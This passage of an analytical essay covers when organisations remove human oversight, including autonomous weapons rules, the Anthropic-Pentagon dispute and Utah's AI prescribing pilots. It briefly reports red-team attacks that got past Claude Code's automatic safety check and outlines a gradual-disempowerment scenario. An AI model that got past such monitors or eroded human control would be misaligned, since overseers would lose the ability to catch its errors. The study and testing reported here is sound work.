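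This would be like moving the invoice clerk from approving payments to watching the queue. Under the doctrine, commanders should also avoid relying too much on AI without human oversight, and they remain responsible for following the law of war. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

Asked about the document, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That can be true today even if the doctrine describes a later period. The statement is less reassuring about what happens when the number of targets grows faster than the staff.

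On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Supervision would satisfy that definition, and correcting a system only after its first mistaken strike might satisfy it too.

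The deadline was 3 September. No update was public by early December, and Military Times still described the 2023 text as the requirement in its coverage of the September hearing.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks of such a quick revision. He warned about attacks on friendly forces and civilians, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A country that hosts American bases might close them after an accident, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

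Congress could put firmer rules into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes rules that the Senate Armed Services Committee included in its June draft of the annual defence bill. The military would have to give operators a way to intervene or stop a weapon, keep records of how it selected its targets, and log failures and near misses in a central database. The bill would write the existing review process into law and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also tell the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons, so it aims to regulate them without discouraging their use.

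Several Democrats introduced bills of their own, including one by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that would ban using AI in choosing nuclear targets. The committee left that ban out. The provisions it did include will take effect only if they remain in the final defence bill, which Congress had not settled by the beginning of December. Their value would also depend on money for testing, and the same budget request that funds new drones would cut the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds.

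Hegseth is reorganising the military around these weapons. On 30 September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin work by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander to the president by 7 January. The mission statement is about building cheap unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers, and the part Vincent quotes doesn't mention human judgement.

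According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command without new legislation, but the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special powers over budgets and purchasing may need a law. The Senate committee's bill provides for a similar command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for it in the final bill as doubtful.

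### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running on classified networks, refused to drop contract restrictions that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about timing. It called partly autonomous weapons, such as those in Ukraine, vital for defending democracy, and said that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. But it argued that today's leading models are not reliable enough to control them, and that the safeguards such weapons would need don't exist yet.

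In March the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which allowed it to stop contractors from using the company's products. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that one of the designations was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

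On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) explains that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, but the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law treats a supplier's open and honest restrictions as a supply chain risk.

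Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force unless Anthropic wins the case.

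The Pentagon has a serious point about dependence on suppliers. A commander can't plan an operation around software that might refuse a task halfway through, and elected governments, not companies, are supposed to decide how a country fights. Trump's memorandum goes further, requiring that no supplier be able to disable or change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. But a restriction stated in the contract doesn't surprise anyone, and the government can buy from another supplier.

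A supplier's contract gives civilians little protection, because if Anthropic's restriction keeps Claude out of a weapon, the military can install a competitor's model. The restriction mattered mostly because the public could see it, while the official standard is vague and the reviews are secret.

### The talks in Geneva and the British position

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few countries can delay an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

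In November 2026, the members agreed to something more modest. Anews reports that a group of government experts has until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't given a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before.

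The Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and those that target people directly rather than objects such as tanks or missiles. For other autonomous weapons, its 2021 position paper suggested limits on the types of target, on how long, how widely and on what scale they may operate, and on their use where civilians are present. It also proposed that a person be able to supervise each weapon and switch it off in time.

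Like caps on a payment system, these limits are verifiable but don't rule out harm within them. An inspector can check whether a weapon stops after 30 minutes or ten kilometres, whereas nobody can measure "appropriate" judgement. But a weapon can still kill a farmer on his tractor in the first minute, well inside the permitted area. The ban on unpredictable weapons would need a test for predictability that states could agree on. It would also be hard to verify, since a software update could turn a permitted weapon into a forbidden one.

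Britain's Ministry of Defence uses several phrases for the human role. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, quotes a 2024 ministry policy that requires "appropriate human oversight". Another ministry document refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". "Meaningful human control" is the standard that 42 states supported in a joint statement in 2025, while "context-appropriate human involvement" is nearly as flexible as the American wording.

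A House of Lords committee criticised this vagueness in *Proceed with Caution* (2023). It urged the government to define autonomous weapons, so that Parliament and the public could tell what ministers were promising, and to work for a ban on AI in the control of nuclear weapons. The government replied in 2024 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop any, but it declined to adopt an official definition. Without one, it is hard to hold the government to its promise, because "fully autonomous" could mean a weapon that sets its own goals, which no country has, or one that selects and attacks targets after launch, which several defensive systems already come close to doing.

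### The case for autonomy

Advocates of autonomy cite speed and jamming first. A ship's crew may be unable to deal with several missiles at once, and a drone that has lost its link to its operator can't receive permission to attack. Jamming stops drones that need a pilot but not those that don't, so each side has a reason to remove human checks in case its enemy does. People are also scarce. CSIS estimates that an attack by one small drone in Ukraine usually takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. If every drone needs its own pilot, an army can't use a hundred times as many drones without a hundred times as many pilots.

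Autonomy could also prevent some casualties caused by human error. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) recounts a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, when Ray Ramos led an American Ranger platoon. Twenty hours into the fight, intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, and he gave permission to fire. The platoon hit the wrong location and wounded two of their own side. A machine doesn't get tired, frightened or angry. It could also hold its fire longer than a soldier would, because only equipment is at risk if the enemy shoots first.

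Ramos thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but he opposes letting it make the decision. He argues that ground combat is too confusing for systems that compare images with learned patterns. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier uses context to tell which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where the surroundings are simpler.

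That division is sensible, but the Patriot cases are a reason not to apply it too simply. The sky over Iraq held little besides aircraft and missiles, and the system still confused the two. Clutter matters, but so do the number of friendly or civilian objects present and how closely they resemble a target.

### The case against

The strongest practical objection is that AI systems are unpredictable. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that a small change in the input to a statistical AI system can produce a very different output. An enemy will look for such changes. The errors can also spread, which human errors rarely do. A frightened soldier may misjudge one car, but 5,000 drones running the same software may all misjudge the same kind of car until somebody notices and updates them.

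Critics also ask who would be responsible for a wrongful attack. It could be the commander who launched the weapon, and both the directive and the new doctrine keep commanders responsible. Holding the commander responsible works if they could foresee what the weapon might do. An officer who sends a weapon that attacks trucks into a town full of delivery vans is to blame for the result, just as if they had shelled the town. But it works badly if the weapon does something that neither its tests nor its training material suggested. Better predictions of how a weapon will behave would therefore address much of this objection too.

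The argument from dignity is that a machine shouldn't decide to kill a human being, even if it makes no mistakes. Guterres has called such weapons "morally repugnant". Defenders reply that a person killed by a bomb dropped from 10,000 metres gets no more individual consideration, which is true of a good deal of modern war. But someone at least decided that bombing that building on that day was worth the deaths, and a weapon that attacks anyone who fits a profile removes even that decision. The dignity argument has little force against a system that shoots down missiles, which fits the Red Cross's distinction between weapons that target objects and those that target people.

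The September hearing opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an army squad leader who in 2004 came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq. He had seconds to decide what to do. He looked one of them in the eye, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were brothers of a bridegroom, celebrating his wedding. A machine operating under a rule that permitted firing on armed men would have been allowed to kill them.

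Ramos had more information than Ellison and made the wrong choice. Neither story shows how often soldiers get such decisions right, or whether a machine would get them right more often. Finding out would take the same kind of test as for the accounts clerk. Soldiers and systems, separately and together, would judge staged scenes with known answers, some of them as misleading as the wedding party. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the commission at the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She wants such tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can actually interrupt the system.

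## Deciding whether to remove the person to save time or money

Organisations remove people from decisions to save time or money. Speed matters when a rival can act first. A trading firm that waits ten seconds for approval may miss the price, and an army may lose to an enemy that doesn't wait. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". By contrast, a company that pays its suppliers at the end of the month gains nothing by approving an invoice within a second.

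When checking work takes longer than producing it, people are much more tempted to skip the check, even if it is as useful as before. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a change to a program and a colleague needs 30 to review it. Dropping the review would let the team produce 1.5 times as much. If an AI agent writes the change in 5 minutes and the review still takes 30, dropping the review would let the team produce seven times as much.

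### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this imbalance. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) They argue that as AI labour gets cheap, people's capacity to check it becomes the scarce resource. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of checking it depends on people:

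**cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience**

A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good bet. Experienced people can often foresee the outcome, which shortens the wait, but they also charge more. Catalini and colleagues sort tasks into four groups by comparing the two costs:

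| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | AI does the work and people check it | AI does the work and nobody checks it properly |
| **Expensive to automate** | People do the work and others can check it | People do the work and others have to trust them |

The danger is in the top-right group of tasks, where a company gains by using AI even without checks because it keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how many tasks are in that group.

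Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two systems can share blind spots. The evidence from Claude Code is more encouraging. Its automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with invented cases, the check missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. But these figures don't show whether the agent and the check tend to go wrong on the same cases, which is what the warning is mainly about.

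There is some evidence on how much output people gain by dropping approvals. Anthropic found that, in organisations that have adopted Claude Code's auto mode, people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The comparison wasn't randomised, so the most productive programmers may have been the first to switch. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful work.

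The gain is also far below the sevenfold increase in the example, probably because people still review the finished work. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents work overnight and engineers review the results in the morning. If removing an earlier check leads to 25% more changes and the engineers spend the same hours reviewing them, each change gets 20% less of their time, which can weaken the review.

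### Two rivals

Competition can push companies to drop a review that both would rather keep. Suppose two lenders have staff who check every loan. A lender that drops this review can answer faster and charge less, so it takes customers from the other. If both drop it, neither gains customers, but both make more bad loans. Their yearly profits, in millions, might be:

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
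|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A drops review** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B keeps its review, A earns 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If B drops its review, A earns 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. A therefore earns more without review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop review and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

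Now suppose that a lender without review has to pay for the extra mistakes, at an average cost of 2. Dropping review then brings in 2 if the rival keeps it and nothing if the rival drops it. Keeping review still brings in 3 or 1 in the same two cases, so both lenders keep it. Any cost above 1 would have this effect, because without the cost each lender gains 1 by dropping review. But this works only if the lender actually pays. If only one wronged borrower in 20 makes a claim, and compensation equals the harm, the lender pays for a twentieth of the harm it causes.

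The model fails if the reviewers catch nothing. Suppose review costs each lender 1 and prevents no bad loans. If both lenders drop it, each earns 4 instead of 3. Competition has then removed waste that a penalty for dropping review would preserve. It is better to make lenders pay for harm whether or not a person reviewed the loan. Lenders can then drop reviewers who don't reduce that bill and keep those who reduce it by more than they cost.

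### Why removal can be right

The case for removing the person is strongest where the system makes better decisions than its reviewer. In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, when the AI outperformed the person, adding the person lowered performance on average. An organisation with such a system may therefore be paying for a reviewer who makes its decisions worse.

Waiting can also do harm. A patient whose blood pressure tablets run out on a Friday may miss doses until a doctor answers. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, attributes over $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs to patients not taking their medicines. Oskowitz has a commercial interest, since Doctronic sells AI renewals. Faster renewals could save only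 part of this sum, because people also skip medicines for many other reasons, such as side effects.

A reviewer who catches nothing can also create the false reassurance that Green warned about. For example, a refused customer may not appeal if a person seems to have considered the case. Removing the reviewer at least makes it obvious that nobody is checking.

### What removal can cost later

Removing the person saves money immediately, but the resulting losses may take years to appear. Suppose a review costs $2 and the system makes a $1 million mistake once in every 100,000 cases. The average loss is $10 a case, so a reviewer who catches half of these mistakes is worth $5 a case. But a company with 20,000 cases a year would see such a mistake only once in five years on average. If a manager removes the reviewer, the company saves $40,000 a year and has a 55% chance of going the first three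 years without such a mistake, so the decision would probably look like a success.

Removing the person can be hard to reverse if skill is lost. If a tenth of the reviewers leave every year and the company doesn't replace them, about six out of ten remain after five years, and nobody younger has learned the job. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". Their model multiplies study by practice, so study alone never produces an expert. They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That finding fits the theory, but it measures employment, not skill. Catalini and colleagues propose training people on realistic simulations, which would help only if somebody pays for practice that produces nothing to sell.

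Removing the person can also leave nobody answerable, because everyone involved can blame the others. Dodig-Crnkovic calls this problem "many hands". Naming one person as responsible doesn't solve it. A doctor, for example, can be liable for a prescription they never saw and couldn't have stopped. This is fair only if the doctor can suspend the system and controls something that matters, such as the list of drugs it may prescribe.

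### Many small removals

An organisation can have good reasons to remove one reviewer and still contribute to a larger loss if others do the same. If one bank in ten replaces its loan officers with software, an applicant it refuses can still explain a gap in their earnings to a loan officer at another bank, but they lose that option if all ten banks do so.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that all three serve people fairly well partly because people steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content, but it would have much less reason to listen to them if its revenue came from taxes on AI profits.

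This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Companies that keep strict oversight lose business to those that don't, and companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence the laws that might restrain them. In the milder version, people remain well off but lose their say in what the economy produces. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become irreversible and even lead to human extinction, and they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

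*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this scenario and in a similar one by Kasirzadeh, and points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The criticism is fair for the later steps. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and the scenario depends on their failing to use those votes effectively for years. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic pressure also weakens political resistance, which is plausible but doesn't show how likely the outcome is. Oil states are a rough comparison. Several governments that depend on oil revenue largely ignore their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one.

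Some economists expect people to do well materially. In a model by Restrepo that Catalini and colleagues discuss, total wages stay at least as high as before, although labour's share of the economy falls towards zero. This is compatible with the milder version of disempowerment, because people can be comfortable and still have little bargaining power.

The early steps are less speculative, because ordinary competition is enough to produce them. A bank won't include the tenth bank's effect on applicants in its own calculation, so lawmakers have to consider it. They could, for example, require every lender to let applicants appeal to a person.

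### Removing the doctor in stages

Utah is testing a way to remove people gradually. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the company Nolla Health began offering AI-generated acne prescriptions there on 5 October 2026. Adult patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne, picks from eight topical medicines, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The pilot runs for a year.

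Doctors do less as the number of patients grows. If they find no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases:

| Stage | What doctors do | Error rate that zero errors can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approve every prescription before it goes out | Up to about 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Review every prescription afterwards | Up to about 0.6%, counting all 500 |
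| Later patients | Review a sample | Up to about 3% for each sample of 100 |

Accounts of the last stage differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly samples, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires monthly samples of at least 10%.

According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the system can advance after its first 100 patients only if doctors agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it never misses a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy or severe acne that obliges it to block the case or refer it to a doctor. The second requirement is less strict than it sounds, because only patients who have such a condition test it. If 10 of the first 100 do and the system catches them all, it might still miss up to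 26% of such patients in future.

A clean record wouldn't rule out other problems. An error that occurs once in 10,000 prescriptions has a 5% chance of appearing in the first 500. If the app later writes five harmful prescriptions in 1,000, a 10% sample will miss all five about 59% of the time. The reviewing doctors also rely largely on the information the patient gave the app, so if a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, the doctor and the software can make the same mistake. Nor can a doctor who reviews a prescription when it's written detect a reaction that starts months later.

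These gaps are tolerable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. They would not be tolerable for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000, because 500 cases could easily pass without a death even if the drug carried that risk.

KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports that Nolla's supporters point to the wait for a dermatologist, which the company says averages 61 days in Utah. The app would still eliminate nearly all of that wait if a doctor approved its prescriptions the same day, so the delay is a weak argument for removing the doctor. Removing the doctor mainly saves the doctor's pay, which matters to a service that costs about $5 a month.

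An earlier pilot in Utah suggests that the stages can keep a company from advancing. Since January, Doctronic's system has recommended renewals of prescriptions that a doctor originally wrote. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, too few to meet Nolla's 95% standard. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They also thought the system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them.

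Under the original rule, the company could leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total. The state then changed the rule to 250 for each group of medicines and removed two drugs from the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents, and clinicians were still authorising every request.

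### What keeps people in place

**Liability** gives a company a reason to keep reviewers who prevent harm. Utah suspended some of its licensing rules for the pilots but left patients free to sue. Companies can't broadly disclaim responsibility for medical harm, and a licensed physician's name is on every prescription. Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems the system causes, according to Drug Topics (2026). But Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, finds the contract unclear about what would happen if a prescribing error injured a patient.

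**Insurance** replaces the risk of a rare, large loss with a regular payment. Utah requires companies to insure against the risks of AI prescribing, or set aside their own money, before they enrol a patient. If one prescription in 10,000 causes $500,000 of harm, an insurer must charge at least $50 per prescription to cover it. A $10 review that prevents half of the harm then saves $25 and pays for itself. If the rate is one in a million, the minimum charge is 50 cents and the review loses money. With a new system, nobody has enough records to know which rate is right. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend standard incident reports that insurers can use to price the risk.

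**Professional rules** can slow removal even when the company and the government want it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) protested that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state signed it, and asked for a suspension. The state refused. Nolla, however, met the board before starting its own pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Doctors have a financial interest as well as a duty to patients, so their objections need evidence like anyone else's. The rules can also change to allow removal. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* describes bills in Iowa and Idaho that would license AI systems to diagnose or prescribe without human supervision, subject to audits.

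**Mutual agreements** matter most where no court has power over both rivals. In the lenders' example, each lender would earn 3 under an agreement to keep human review, but either could earn 4 by secretly breaking it, so the agreement needs inspection. An inspector can examine a bank's review records and interview its staff, but enemies rarely let each other examine the software in their weapons.

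### Conditions for removing and reinstating the person

An organisation should remove the person from a decision only if:

- neither law nor ethics reserves the decision for a person
- a test with planted errors shows that the reviewer adds less than they cost, even with enough time and information, or that another check catches more
- the system has handled enough cases without a serious error, which means about 3,000 if the organisation can tolerate one in 1,000
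- limits outside the system cap the damage from faults that the tests missed
- anyone the decision affects can reach a person with the power to change it
- a named person or company answers for mistakes and can pay for them
- enough staff still practise the work to take it back.

It should bring the person back if:

- the system makes a single severe error
- the error rate in the samples passes a level that the organisation chose beforehand
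- the supplier changes the model, or the system starts to handle a new kind of case
- the reviewers fall behind with the samples
- the insurer withdraws its cover.

A change of model belongs on the list because, once an organisation has accepted a tool, the supplier may alter it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again. Mello calls this "scope creep". The old version's clean record doesn't show that the new one is reliable.

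Someone who doesn't profit from removing the person should be able to order that person's return, and there must be enough staff to take the work back. In Utah, a severe adverse event pauses autonomous prescribing and sends every case back to a physician. If the app were writing 1,000 prescriptions a week and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take about 83 hours a week and require four doctors with 25 hours each to spare. A company that no longer had those doctors would have to stop prescribing until it found some. Patients who need insulin couldn't wait that long, though those who need acne cream could.
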